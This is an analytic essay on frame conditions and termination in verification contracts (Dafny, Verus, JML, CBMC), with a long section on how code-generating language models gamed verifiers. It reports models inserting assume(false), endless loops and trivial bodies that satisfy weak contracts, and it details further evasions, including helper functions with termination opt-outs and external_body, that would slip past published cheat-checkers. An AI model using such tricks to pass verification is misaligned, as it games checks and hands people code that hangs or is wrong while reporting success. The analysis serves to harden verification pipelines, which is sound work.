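  while true do a[0] := 3
```

A function can overwrite the caller's array and then never return. If the contract doesn't require termination, this function satisfies an empty frame condition under the "modify" reading, because there is no final state in which to compare a[0] with its old value. Under the "write" reading, the first assignment to the array violates the frame condition, whether or not the function returns.

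### Damage inside the permitted state

A frame condition protects what lies outside it. Inside, the postcondition is again the only restriction. Consider a function that swaps two elements:

```
function swap(a: array of integers, i: integer, j: integer)
  requires  0 <= i < length(a)  and  0 <= j < length(a)
  modifies  a
  ensures   a[i] = old(a[j])  and  a[j] = old(a[i])
```

The frame condition is correct, since swap does have to change the array, and the postcondition describes the swap exactly. But a body can exchange the two elements and set the others to 0. With i = 0 and j = 1, it turns [3, 9, 4, 7] into [9, 3, 0, 0] and satisfies the contract. The missing clause is:

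```
  ensures   for every k with 0 <= k < length(a), k ≠ i and k ≠ j:
              a[k] = old(a[k])
```

A finer frame can replace the extra postcondition. JML and ACSL let the author name single elements or ranges, so a frame of a[i] and a[j] protects the rest of the array. In Dafny, if a method changes one of an object's six fields, its author can name that field instead of permitting changes to the whole object and then listing the other five as unchanged. Dafny has no similar form for array elements, a limitation its manual calls unfortunate, so arrays still need the extra postcondition.

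Specification writers sometimes use a weaker clause, which Dafny's manual recommends for sorting, that requires the final array to be a permutation of the original. This is not enough for swap. It rules out [9, 3, 0, 0], because the 4 and the 7 are gone, but it allows [9, 3, 7, 4].

A specification for sorting in place needs a clause requiring the final array to be a permutation of the original, and no frame condition can replace it. Any element may have to move, so the frame must include the whole array. If the postcondition requires only nondecreasing order, a body that fills the array with zeros satisfies it.

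How much a frame permits can also depend on how the program lays out its memory. In the vector example from CPROVER's manual, the size field, the data and one extra byte sit in a single block. Besides clearing the data, the body makes two stray writes, one to the size field and one to the extra byte. The manual tries three frames:

- A frame that covers exactly the data rejects both stray writes.
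- A frame that runs from the start of the data to the end of the block accepts the write to the extra byte.
- A frame that covers the whole block accepts everything, "perhaps mistakenly", as the manual remarks.

All three look reasonable to a reader who thinks of the data as a separate object.

### Callers can expose a missing frame

In practice, missing frame conditions come to light more often than missing termination requirements, because they get in the way of other proofs. Between checking a call's precondition and assuming its postcondition, a modular verifier gives an arbitrary value to every location that the function may change. In LARA's example, a procedure test sets y to 0 and x to 2, calls inc and asserts that x is still 2. If inc has no frame condition, and the tool takes this to mean that anything may change, the verifier analyses roughly this program:

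```
  y := 0;  x := 2;
  assert y >= 0;               precondition of inc
  y1 := y;
  x, y, z := arbitrary values;
  assume y = y1 + 1;           postcondition of inc
  assert x = 2                 cannot be proved
```

With "modifies y" in the contract, only y receives an arbitrary value. The verifier still knows that x is 2, and the assertion succeeds.

OpenJML's tutorial shows the same failure with two counters. Each has a method that increments it, and both methods verify. A test sets the counters to 0, calls the first method and asserts that the second counter is still 0. OpenJML cannot prove the assertion, although the body of the first method never changes the second counter. When a contract has no frame clause, OpenJML assumes that the method may change everything, and the tutorial concludes that any method called within a program must have a frame clause.

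Suppose a caller passes [3, 9, 4] to max and then asserts that m is 9. After the call, the verifier treats the array's contents as unknown. The contract guarantees only that m is the largest of them, so m could be any integer. The assertion fails even if the body scans the array without changing it, because the verifier uses only the contract. The author therefore sees an error before anyone writes a body that exploits the missing frame condition.

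Omitting a frame condition makes callers harder to verify, but omitting a termination requirement does not, unless the callers have to prove their own termination. To prove an assertion after a call, the verifier must show that it holds in every state in which the call might return. Without a frame condition, there are more such states to cover. Leaving out the termination requirement adds none, so the caller may assume the same postcondition as before. Either omission makes the body easier to verify.

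This argument depends on the tool's default. According to CPROVER's manual, a CBMC function without an "assigns" clause may change nothing outside its own memory, which is the opposite of OpenJML's default. Under that rule, the body of max that overwrites the array fails at its first assignment to the array, and callers can rely on the array's contents. Either default is sound if the tool applies it both when checking the body and when checking callers. If a tool let the body write anywhere but let callers assume that nothing had changed, it would prove false assertions.

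Under the permissive default, the warning appears only when the tool verifies a caller. There may be no such caller for a top-level function, a library function whose users write unverified code, or a programming exercise that consists of a single function and its contract. In those cases the tool accepts the overwriting body, and nothing else in the project fails.

Even verified callers may miss the problem, since they notice it only if they need a fact that the missing frame condition would have preserved. A caller might use max to turn scores into distances from the best score:

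```
function distances(a: array of integers)
  requires  length(a) > 0
  ensures   for every k with 0 <= k < length(a):  a[k] >= 0

  m := max(a);  i := 0;
  while i < length(a) do
    a[i] := m - a[i];
    i := i + 1
```

distances turns [3, 9, 4] into [6, 0, 5] if max only reads the array, and into [0, 0, 0] if max overwrites it. Since distances has no frame condition, it verifies in both cases. After the call to max, the proof needs only the fact that no element exceeds m, which is also true of the overwritten array. If the postcondition of distances had related the final elements to the original ones, the proof would have failed and exposed the gap in max's contract. A frame condition of "modifies a" on distances would have exposed it too, because max, without a frame clause, may change locations outside a. But the author could satisfy the verifier by adding "modifies a" to max as well,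 and the overwriting body would still pass.

The fix can also be too narrow. In the example with two counters, the author could add a postcondition requiring the second counter to keep its value. The test would then pass, but the method could still change every other variable in the program.

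## Have code-generating models used these gaps?

Language models have exploited missing termination conditions. In the clearest published case, a model got Verus to accept a function by adding an endless loop to it. Models have also exploited weak postconditions in Dafny and Lean. There is much less evidence that they have exploited missing frame conditions, and none of the exploits described below does so.

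### AlphaVerus without its filters

Late in 2024, Verus had fewer than ten public repositories, too few to train a model on. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, therefore had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, translate programs from Dafny, an older language with more verified code. Their system works in rounds:

1. The model writes 256 translations of each Dafny program, and Verus checks them.
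2. If none of them verifies, the model revises those with valid syntax, guided by Verus's error messages.
3. Filters discard translations that verify for the wrong reasons.
4. The remaining translations join a pool, and the system puts a random selection from it into later prompts as examples.

The model's weights never change, so it improves only through the examples it receives. It translates each program's contract along with the code, so it can pass verification by weakening the contract as well as by exploiting gaps in it.

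The authors ran the system without the filters on 100 programs from DafnyBench to find out what the filters contributed. A large fraction of the programs verified, but mainly because of the statement `assume(false)`, which makes Verus take "false" as true from that point on, so every later proof obligation succeeds. Programmers normally use the statement while debugging a proof. It first appeared in a single translation, which verified, joined the pool and became an example in later prompts. Soon the model was using `assume(false)` in every program, and the number of correct translations levelled off.

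In a proof, `assume(false)` has the same effect as an endless loop under partial correctness, since the verifier may assume "false" after either one. A simple text search finds `assume(false)`, but an endless loop needs no special keyword, so banning the statement leaves a close substitute available. When the authors blocked `assume(false)`, the model moved on to other exploits, including trivial contracts, small gaps in translated contracts, and "rare debug statements such as allowing infinite loops".

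The account of the experiment doesn't name those statements, print a program that uses them or say how many of the 100 translations used them. It gives the order in which the exploits appeared, but not how common the later ones were. It does give a figure for weak contracts. In the full run, the system also prompted the model to look for trivial bodies that satisfied the translated contracts. It collected 579 that verified, compared with 247 translations that passed all the filters.

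### An endless loop after correct code

The clearest example comes from Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling*. They built VeruSyn, a pipeline in which a language model writes Verus programs and the verified ones become training data for the next model. One output concerns a function called `rolling_max`, a close relative of max. It takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, in which each entry is the largest number up to that position. For [3, 9, 4], it should return [3, 9, 9]. In the notation used for max, the body is:

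```
  best := the smallest 32-bit integer;  result := the empty list;
  for each x in numbers do
    if x > best then best := x;
    append best to result;
  while true do skip;
  return result
```

Everything before the endless loop is correct, and without that loop the function would return [3, 9, 9]. The code lacks a loop invariant, which would have to relate `best` and the entries of `result` to the numbers seen so far. The model instead added the endless loop, written in Rust as `loop { assert(true); }`. The contract restricts only the returned list, and the function never reaches its return statement, so Verus had nothing to prove about the list.

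The exploit got a working function through Verus by making it hang on every input. Verus would have rejected the correct original for lacking an invariant. A single test with a time limit would have exposed the problem.

Di and colleagues describe three ways in which models cheated: changing the contract (the most common), adding assumptions, and adding endless loops. Smaller models were especially prone to cheating. They also observe that training becomes "very ineffective" if such outputs stay in the data, because the model then cheats more and more. Exploits spread in the same way in AlphaVerus, but only through the model's prompt, whereas here they enter its weights. Di and colleagues report no experiment that compares training with and without filtering out these outputs.

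Neither paper reports how often endless loops occurred, and VeruSyn's totals don't show it. The VeruSyn dataset shrank from 7.7 million verified programs to 6.9 million when it was updated after Verus began to require a termination measure for every loop. Some of the lost programs may have contained endless loops. But a language model did the updating and also had to adapt the programs to other changes in Verus, so programs that always stop could have been lost too.

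### Weak postconditions

There is more evidence on weak postconditions. For the Lean task LC0033, from the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues, a model returned the empty list, which is one of many wrong answers that the contract allows. The faulty clause applies to each number separately, so a function body may leave out any of them. For the input [5, 3, 5, 2], the intended answer is [2, 3, 5], but [2, 5], [3] and the empty list all satisfy the contract.

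Aggarwal and colleagues print a similar task, `unique_sorted`, that avoids the problem by using separate clauses. One requires every number in the result to come from the input, and another requires every number in the input to appear in the result. An empty result violates the second clause unless the input is empty too.

The answer to LC0033 gives the person who commissioned the code a function that throws away the data, but calling it cheating may be too harsh. The model did not alter the contract or add an assumption, and in this kind of task it usually receives no description in words. Bursuc and colleagues write that models were "correctly giving trivial solutions" when Dafny specifications were weak. They read five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and source, and estimated from these that about 9% of specifications were too weak. Another 15% were poorly translated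 from other languages.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it rewards such answers. Tan trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 Dafny tasks. The model made eight attempts at each task in a batch. An attempt scored 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It scored 0 if it did neither, changed a precondition or postcondition, or switched off the verifier. The table shows the average reward during this run and a later one on filtered tasks.

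| Run | Training step | Reward in training | Reward on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0 | – | 0.022 |
| Original tasks | 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Original tasks | 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 0 | – | 0.003 |
| Filtered tasks | 120 | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| Filtered tasks | 150 | 0.090 | 0.097 |

Code that compiles but does not verify earns 0.1, so these rewards can slightly overstate the success rate. A reward of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the held-out attempts verified. After step 430 of the first run, the training reward kept rising while the held-out reward fell, which Tan takes as a sign of overfitting.

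The curves do not distinguish exploits from real solutions, because an exploit also raises the held-out reward if the held-out tasks have the same weaknesses. Tan found the exploits only by reading logged outputs. Besides the body that returned 0, Tan found one in a task about the area of a farm. The contract required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), a helper function that the task file already defined as ab − a − b + 1. The model's body called the helper. Unlike the constant 0, this gives the right answer, but the model had not worked out anything itself. Over the run, the logged programs became shorter and changed less from one checkpoint to the next.

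For the second run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept 1,149 whose contracts seemed faithful, were not trivial and did not give away too much of the answer. The held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. This is consistent with loopholes having supplied much of the earlier reward, but it does not show how much, because the second run also drew on more sources, used a different output format and left out the easiest tasks, any of which could lower the reward.

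### Do stronger models still do this?

Most of these results come from models that were small or are now old. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, Tan's first model had 7 billion parameters, and VeruSyn's generator was a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. A model that can find the invariant for `rolling_max` does not need an endless loop. Di and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 72% of the 150 small proof tasks in VerusBench within 100 attempts, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, without their extra training, proved 3%.

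The arithmetic of reinforcement learning also suggests that stronger models have less to gain from cheating. Ma and colleagues use a common method that compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group has eight attempts, and each earns 1 if the program is verified and 0 otherwise. One attempt uses an endless loop, and the verification tool does not check termination.

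| Honest attempts that verify (of 7) | Advantage of the endless loop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0 |

Training reinforces only the endless loop when every honest attempt fails, but doesn't favour the loop when they all succeed. A weak model on hard tasks is therefore most at risk of learning to use the loop, and this is where Di and colleagues saw the most cheating.

By October 2026, strong models verified nearly all the tasks in some benchmarks. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% of the held-out code-generation tasks from DafnyBench and 97.3% of those from SWE-Proof. These success rates don't measure how often the model cheats. Programs that alter the contract or assume what they should prove don't count as successes, but a trivial body that satisfies a weak contract does, because the verifier and the audit both accept it.

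The objection about model strength is therefore more convincing for endless loops than for weak contracts. Better models find invariants more easily, but they have no more information about a requirement that the contract omits. The answer to LC0033 came from one of nine off-the-shelf models that Bursuc and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They do not say which one. They had not trained any of the nine against a verifier, so the exploit appeared without their rewarding it.

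### Why there are no frame exploits among these cases

None of these exploits overwrites an array or changes a variable that a contract left unprotected. The cases come from Dafny, Verus and Lean, so they provide no evidence about ACSL. A handful of papers cannot show that frame exploits don't happen, but their absence here still needs explaining, because a body of max that overwrites the array is so easy to write.

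One possible reason is that many benchmark tasks ask for pure functions, which compute a result and have no shared state to damage. The description by Bursuc and colleagues supports this in part. Most of their tasks require exactly one function. They print one task in all three languages, which is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of bits:

- In Dafny, the inputs are sequences, which are values that code cannot modify in place.
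- In Verus, the inputs are shared references to vectors, and Rust does not let a function overwrite a vector's elements through such a reference.
- In Lean, the inputs are lists, and a function returns a new list without altering the old one.

Of the benchmark's 12,504 specifications, 7,141 are in Lean. The two exploited tasks that Tan prints in full take only integers and a sequence. `rolling_max` receives a vector, but under Rust's rules it takes ownership of the vector, so the caller cannot use it afterwards. Overwriting the input would therefore do no harm in any of these tasks.

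Other tasks do involve state that code can change. Ma and colleagues describe DafnyBench as including data-structure manipulation and small verified libraries, and the search function they print takes a Dafny array, which code can overwrite. AlphaVerus learned to translate programs with mutable arrays. Di and colleagues also used 849 proof tasks from real systems, including a memory allocator and an operating system. One function they print removes an element from a stored list in place. Its contract requires the new list to equal the old one without that element, so code that meets it cannot damage the other elements. None of these papers counts the tasks in which a function could damage shared state, so pure functions may explain much of the absence, but not necessarily all of it.

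Frame exploits are also harder to copy, because a body that overwrites its input has to fit the contract. Filling the array with zeros works for max, but it would fail if the contract required a positive result. An endless loop or `assume(false)` works unchanged in any function, whatever its contract. In AlphaVerus, the exploit spread because the model copied it from one program to the next, and such copying favours exploits that need no adapting.

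A frame exploit could also go unnoticed. The automatic checks in these projects look for specific kinds of cheating, such as altered contracts, added assumptions and, in VeruSyn, endless loops. A function body that damages unprotected state does none of these things, so it would count as a success until somebody read the code. Researchers have read only a limited amount of the code. Tan examined five logged tasks, and Bursuc and colleagues read small random samples and found no cheating that their automatic checks had missed.

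Finally, a missing frame clause leaves no gap to exploit if the tool's default is as strict as CBMC's. Such a verifier would have rejected the overwriting body, so no such program would have appeared among the verified outputs.

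## What does Dafny check by default?

Dafny rejects both cheating bodies for max, even though the contract contains neither a termination requirement nor a frame condition, because Dafny applies both by default. A method must terminate, and it may not change any object that existed before the call, unless a clause in its contract permits otherwise.

Dafny separates methods, which contain statements and loops, from functions, which are mathematical definitions with a single expression as their body. The scan for the largest element needs a loop, so max becomes a method:

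```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures  forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures  exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
```

The nonterminating body is `m := 0; while true { }`. Both postconditions pass, as they would under partial correctness. But Dafny also requires a termination measure, and neither this loop nor the recursive version, `m := Max(a)`, has one.

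The overwriting body needs two invariants:

```
  m := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] == 0
  {
    a[i] := 0;
    i := i + 1;
  }
```

This loop stops and establishes both postconditions, but Dafny rejects the assignment `a[i] := 0` because a method without a `modifies` clause may not write to an array it received. The scan that only reads the array still needs its invariant, but Dafny accepts it without any clause about termination or framing.

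The table lists the defaults that Dafny's manual gives for each kind of clause.

| Clause left out | What Dafny assumes |
|---|---|
| requires or ensures | true, which restricts nothing |
| decreases, on a method or function | usually the parameters, in order, as the measure |
| decreases, on a while loop | a measure guessed from the loop's condition |
| modifies, on a method | no existing object may change |
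| modifies, on a loop | the loop may change whatever the surrounding code may change |
| reads, on a method | the method may read anything |
| reads, on a function | the function may read no heap memory |

These defaults don't make up for a missing postcondition, such as one omitted from a sorting method's contract. Dafny's *Releases* page lists no change to the defaults in version 4.10.0 (February 2025) or 4.11.0 (August 2025), and at the end of January 2026 it showed only a nightly build after those.

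### How Dafny finds a termination measure

When a loop's condition has the form A < B, Dafny guesses the measure B − A. For `while i < n` that is n − i, and for the scan in Max it is a.Length − i. A bad guess cannot let an endless loop through, because Dafny must prove that the guessed measure shrinks, just as it would for one the author wrote. The manual gives an example of an easy mistake:

```
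  while i < 100 {
    if i == 17 { continue; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
```

When i reaches 17, the "continue" statement skips the increment. The measure 100 − i stays at 83, and Dafny reports that the loop may not terminate.

The measure may become negative as long as the loop then stops. Dafny's tutorial on termination has a loop that counts from 0 toward 11 in steps of 5. Its measure takes the values 11, 6, 1 and −4, and the loop's condition is false at −4.

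For recursion, the usual guess is the list of parameters, which Dafny compares in lexicographic order. It compares the first components and looks at the second only if the first are equal, so (1, 500) is smaller than (2, 0). The tutorial's example is the Ackermann function, whose recursive calls either lower m, possibly with a much larger n, or keep m the same and lower n, so the pair (m, n) gets smaller with every call. This cannot continue forever, because m can decrease only finitely many times, and n can decrease only finitely many times while m stays the same.

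Most calls aren't recursive, and for these Dafny gets the measure from the call graph, the record of which method calls which. A method that calls nothing has level 0. Without recursion, every method has a higher level than the methods it calls. Dafny's full measure consists of the position of the module (a named group of declarations) in the order of dependence, then the method's level, then the author's measure. If Max calls a helper Larger(x, y) that calls nothing, Max has level 1 and Larger has level 0, so the measure falls at the call whatever the arguments are.

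Methods that call each other share a level, so the rest of the measure must decrease with each call. If two methods each implement max by passing the same array to the other, Dafny guesses that array as the measure for both. The measure never decreases, so Dafny rejects the pair.

Dafny's guessed termination measure can also fail for recursion that does stop. In an example from the manual, A(x) calls B(x), and B(x) calls A(x − 1) unless x is 0. If the measure is x alone, it doesn't shrink when A calls B. The programmer can fix this by writing "decreases x, 1" for A and "decreases x, 0" for B. Starting from A(2), the measure then decreases through (2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

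Dafny exempts recursive calls that define infinite data from needing a decreasing measure. For example, the function Up(n) describes the endless list n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on, as n followed by Up(n + 1). No measure shrinks from one call to the next, so Dafny instead requires the call to sit directly inside the construction of a list element. This ensures that producing each next element takes a finite amount of work. Any other recursive call needs a decreasing measure as usual.

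These checks can miss errors if Dafny implements them incorrectly. In *Recursive decreases not checked properly*, Dafny's designer, Rustan Leino, reported a bug in version 4.9.1 with two functions. F(x) returns G(x) − 1, G(x) returns F(x), and each gives the other as its measure. Dafny reported no errors, and the compiled program called back and forth until its stack overflowed. Dafny could prove the obligations because the measures mentioned the functions being checked. Leino proposed forbidding such measures, but the notes for the next two releases do not list that fix. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, a 2026 paper, points out that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier correct. It presents a replacement for the part that generates proof obligations and proves the replacement correct, for a subset of the language that includes loops, arrays and mutually recursive methods.

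### The opt-out and how it spreads

A programmer can skip a loop's termination proof by writing "decreases *" on it. Some programs need this, such as a server meant to run forever or the Collatz loop, for which nobody has yet found a termination measure. According to the manual, the feature is sound only with respect to partial correctness.

Marking the loop is not enough. A method that contains a possibly non-terminating loop must carry the same clause in its own contract, so the endless version of Max verifies only in this form:

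```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures  forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures  exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
  decreases *
{
  m := 0;
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

Callers then need the clause too. If a method Report calls Max, and Main calls Report, both must declare "decreases *". A person who reads only the contracts can therefore see the opt-out at every level. Under Jessie's old default, by contrast, the author opted out by omitting a measure, and the contract looked the same either way. If somebody sets Report's contract in advance without the clause, a model that writes the rest of the program cannot use the opt-out in any method that Report calls, including helpers the model adds.

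Dafny's `for i := 0 to *` loop, which counts upwards without limit, can opt out of the termination check without an explicit `decreases *`. If the loop has no `decreases` clause, Dafny assumes `decreases *`. The enclosing method must still declare `decreases *`, so searching its contract reveals the opt-out even though searching its body does not.

Functions and ghost methods, including lemmas, cannot opt out of termination checking, since a non-terminating one could prove "false" about code that does stop. Leino's *Well-founded Functions and Extreme Predicates in Dafny* states that, for the Fibonacci function, both n − 2 and n − 1 must be smaller than n for every n ≥ 2, in an ordering without infinite descending chains.

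### What a method may change

Dafny's frames cover the heap, which holds the arrays and objects that code reaches through references. Local variables are not on the heap, and sequences and sets are plain values, like integers. Dafny has no mutable global variables like the `balance` that a body of max could set to 0. Every mutable field belongs to an object, so Max would need a reference to that object, and even then its empty frame would forbid the write.

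An author can switch off Dafny's termination check with `decreases *`, but there is no `modifies *`, so they must name the objects a method may write to. Dafny's default is the opposite of OpenJML's, where a method without a frame clause may change anything.

A method may always write to objects that it allocates. Max could copy the array, sort the copy and return its last element. Dafny would reject the same sort on the original array, even if the body restored the order afterwards. Writing to new objects is safe because the caller cannot have stored anything in an object that did not exist before the call.

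Dafny can verify that an object allocated by a called method or constructor is new only if the contract guarantees it. In an example from Dafny's FAQ, a constructor allocates an array, and Main then calls a method that fills it. Main has no `modifies` clause, so Dafny rejects the call, even though the array is new. Dafny checks Main using the constructor's contract, not its body, and the contract omits that fact. The missing postcondition is `fresh(intarray)`, which means that the array did not exist before the constructor was called.

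A frame usually covers whole objects. "modifies c" permits changes to every field of c, and a backquote narrows this to one field, as in ``modifies c`data``. Neither form permits changes to other objects that those fields refer to. In *dafny context modifies clause error*, Pecher put "modifies this" on a method and still got an error about an array element, because the clause covered the field that refers to the array but not the array's contents.

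Dafny also treats an array as one object, and the "modifies" clause has no narrower form for individual elements. In *specifying modification of part of an array in dafny*, Cleaveland wanted a step of quicksort to change only one segment of an array and tried to list that segment's elements in the "modifies" clause. Dafny's type checker rejected the list because a[x] refers to the integer stored there, not the location. James Wilcox advised the same fix as for swap, which is to add a postcondition that requires the other elements to stay unchanged.

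A selection sort in a collection of Dafny programs on Hugging Face has a contract of this kind. The method sorts the elements from index c up to, but not including, f, and its frame is the whole array. One postcondition requires this segment to be in order, and another requires it to contain the same values as before, each the same number of times. The last postcondition requires every element outside the segment to keep its old value. With c = 1 and f = 3, the method must turn [7, 9, 3, 4] into [7, 3, 9, 4]. Without this postcondition, it could also return [0, 3, 9, 0].

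Loops have a looser default than methods, but this does not create a loophole. A loop without a "modifies" clause inherits the frame of the surrounding loop or method. If a loop has its own clause, Dafny checks that the surrounding code is allowed to change everything the clause lists. Adding "modifies a" to the loop in the overwriting body therefore does not permit the overwrite.

The loop default can make correct code harder to verify. In another example from Dafny's FAQ, a method with permission to change a counter `c` prints "hello" `c.n` times in a loop and then adds 1 to `c.n`. The loop never changes the counter, but it inherits the method's permission to do so, and the printing method it calls might allocate memory, so Dafny treats the heap as possibly changed. Dafny can't prove that `c.n` has gone up by exactly 1 until the author adds either the invariant `c.n == old(c.n)` or an empty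 frame, `modifies {}`, to the loop.

By default, a method may read any memory, which cannot damage the caller's data. An author can restrict what a method reads with a "reads" clause, for example to verify that it is safe to run concurrently with others. A function may not read anything on the heap unless it declares what it reads, and it may never write.

### What a checking script has to compare

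Dafny's defaults protect the contract of Max only if nobody adds clauses to it. A model that may edit the method's header can add "decreases *" and loop forever, or add "modifies a" and overwrite the array. Both programs verify with every "requires" and "ensures" clause intact. A script that compares only those clauses would accept both programs, and under the definition that Amster and colleagues use, the contract would not have changed. Checking that no original clause was removed would also miss both edits, because they only add clauses.

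The simplest safe rule is that the whole method header must stay identical. This is slightly too strict for recursive methods, where the model may need to supply a termination measure, as in the division of labour that Ma and colleagues use. The script can allow an ordinary `decreases` measure as long as it rejects `decreases *`, which permits non-termination.

A verified caller with a fixed contract would expose either edit, because Dafny rejects a call to a method marked "decreases *" from a method without that mark, and it rejects a call that may change objects outside the caller's frame. Benchmark tasks that consist of a single method have no such caller.

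Other edits avoid the checks without changing these clauses. If a method has no body, the verifier has nothing to check, but callers still rely on its contract. The compiler normally reports the missing body, but the attribute `{:extern}`, for code written in another language, suppresses that report. The foreign code could then hang or write to any memory it can reach.

A loop can also lack a body. Dafny then skips the proof that the loop's measure shrinks, but still assumes that the loop's condition is false afterward. By the manual's rules, deleting the empty braces from `while true { }` in the endless body of Max therefore removes the termination error, and Dafny can still prove both postconditions. The compiler rejects the result, so a pipeline has to compile the program as well as verify it to catch this.

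## What does Verus check by default?

Verus also rejects both cheating bodies for max if the function receives the array through an ordinary read-only reference. Rust's compiler enforces the frame condition by rejecting the overwriting body before any proof begins. Verus itself checks termination, and its check is weaker than Dafny's because it covers a function's own loops and recursion but not the functions it calls.

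In Verus, the contract for max is:

```
fn max(a: &[i32]) -> (m: i32)
    requires a.len() > 0,
    ensures
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> a[k] <= m,
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() && a[k] == m,
```

The type `i32` holds 32-bit integers, and `&[i32]` is a shared reference to a row of them.

### Specification, proof and executable code

Verus gives every expression one of three modes. The table combines the termination rules in the Verus guide with the summary in the slides *Extending Verus with Logical Atomicity* (Bies, Hance and Dreyer, 2026).

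| Mode | What it contains | Does Rust check ownership? | Does it run? | Must it terminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | mathematical definitions and the formulas in contracts | no | no | yes |
| Proof | lemmas and other steps that help the solver | yes | no | yes |
| Executable | ordinary Rust code | yes | yes | no, but loops and recursion need a measure by default |

Verus erases specification and proof code before compilation. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026), which describes a verified optimisation solver, presents this as part of Verus's appeal because the proofs don't slow the solver down.

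Both kinds of ghost code must terminate, because functions like `absurd` and `bogus` would otherwise let an author prove anything about the executable code. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the tool, proves for a small model of the language that specifications and proofs always terminate.

Every recursive specification function therefore needs a "decreases" clause, and Verus must prove that the measure it gives shrinks with each recursive call. The Verus guide's page *decreases … when … via …* gives an example where the proof needs help. The function floor_log2(n) returns 0 if n is at most 1, and otherwise 1 + floor_log2(n >> 1), where n >> 1 drops the last binary digit of n. Starting from 13, the argument goes through 6, 3 and 1, so the result is 3. Verus can't prove on its own that n >> 1 is smaller than n whenever n > 1, so the programmer adds an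 assertion and directs it to a solver for binary arithmetic.

An author can also restrict a definition with a "when" clause. Verus then has to prove that the measure shrinks for inputs that meet the condition, and it treats the function's value as unknown for all other inputs. This doesn't reopen the gap. Even bogus would be harmless with the condition "false", because its equation would never apply.

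### How the default for executable code changed

Verus used to accept endless loops in executable code, which is how the `rolling_max` program passed. A release in autumn 2025 made `decreases` clauses mandatory. The loop that actually scans the array now needs the line `decreases a.len() - i`, which Dafny would have inferred. No measure works for `while true { }`, so Verus rejects the version of `max` that has this loop as its body.

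Di and colleagues, who published the `rolling_max` example, write that Verus made this change "to address this type of cheating". That is plausible, because Bryan Parno, a co-author of the original Verus paper, also worked on AlphaVerus, where a model had used infinite loops to get past the verifier about a year earlier. But the Verus guide doesn't mention models or cheating in its account of the check. Verus's *Lightweight termination checking* calls it a "lint", meaning a check that catches likely mistakes without guaranteeing their absence. The design fits that description better, since a single attribute turns the check off. The check stops a cheating model only if something else prevents the model from adding the attribute.

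The stricter rule seems to cause little trouble for legitimate programs. About 90% of the programs in the VeruSyn dataset still passed after the update, although some had no loops or recursion and so needed no termination measure.

### What the check assumes about called functions

The guide explains that the check proves a function's termination only on the assumption that every function it calls terminates. A model can exploit this by moving the endless loop into a helper:

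```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn scan(a: &[i32]) -> (m: i32)
    requires ...          // same contract as max
    ensures  ...
{
    loop { }
}

fn max(a: &[i32]) -> (m: i32)
    requires ...
    ensures  ...
{
    scan(a)
}
```

The attribute on the first line switches off the termination check for scan, and the endless loop then satisfies both postconditions. max has no loop or recursion of its own, so it needs no termination measure. By the guide's rules, Verus accepts both functions, even though max hangs on every input. Dafny would reject the equivalent max unless its contract also contained "decreases *".

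Verus's *Attributes* reference page confirms that the check does not cover callees. It describes `assume_termination`, an attribute that tells Verus to assume a function terminates, as "currently unneeded" for this reason.

Unverified code has the same effect. Projects often verify only part of a program and mark the rest with `external_body`, which makes Verus use a function's contract and ignore its body. The Verus guide's chapter on basic specifications does this for a function that prints a two-digit number. If scan had that attribute, its body could loop forever, and Verus would still let max rely on its postconditions. The body could also return 0 immediately, even if that is wrong. This makes `external_body` more dangerous than the attribute that only switches off the termination check, which lets scan hang but not return a wrong answer.

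Two functions that call each other don't escape the check, because Verus, like Dafny, requires the measure to fall at every call between them.

The assumption about callees is harmless if Verus has checked every function in the program with the default on. Functions that call nothing then terminate, so functions that call only those terminate too, and so on up to max. This argument doesn't cover threads that wait for each other or functions passed as values. It also fails if any callee is exempt from the check or has a trusted body. Standard library types such as Vec, Rust's growable array, are also trusted, because Verus takes their specifications as axioms.

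The checker that Di and colleagues built to catch cheating would probably miss the helper, `scan`. It fingerprints each specification in the original program and compares it with the specification of the function of the same name in the model's output. Since `scan` is new, the checker has nothing to compare it with. Another filter looks for added assumptions. The tags they name include `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`, but not the termination opt-out. To catch endless loops, they rely on Verus's new requirement, which the opt-out disables.

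### Where the opt-out appears

The attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` can apply to a function, a module or a whole crate (a library or program that Rust compiles as one unit). On a function, it appears directly above the header, where someone reading the contract can notice it. On a crate, it is one line at the top of the main source file, so the contract of max looks the same as it would with the check on, even if max contains the endless loop.

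Callers don't have to repeat the attribute either. In Dafny, a method that calls one marked "decreases *" must carry the same clause, so the clause also appears in the contract that the reader is checking. In Verus, the contract of max doesn't show whether scan has the attribute. Readers have to search the source for it, including the source of every verified library that the program uses. The attribute is a fixed string, so it is easy to search for.

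### How Rust's ownership supplies the frame

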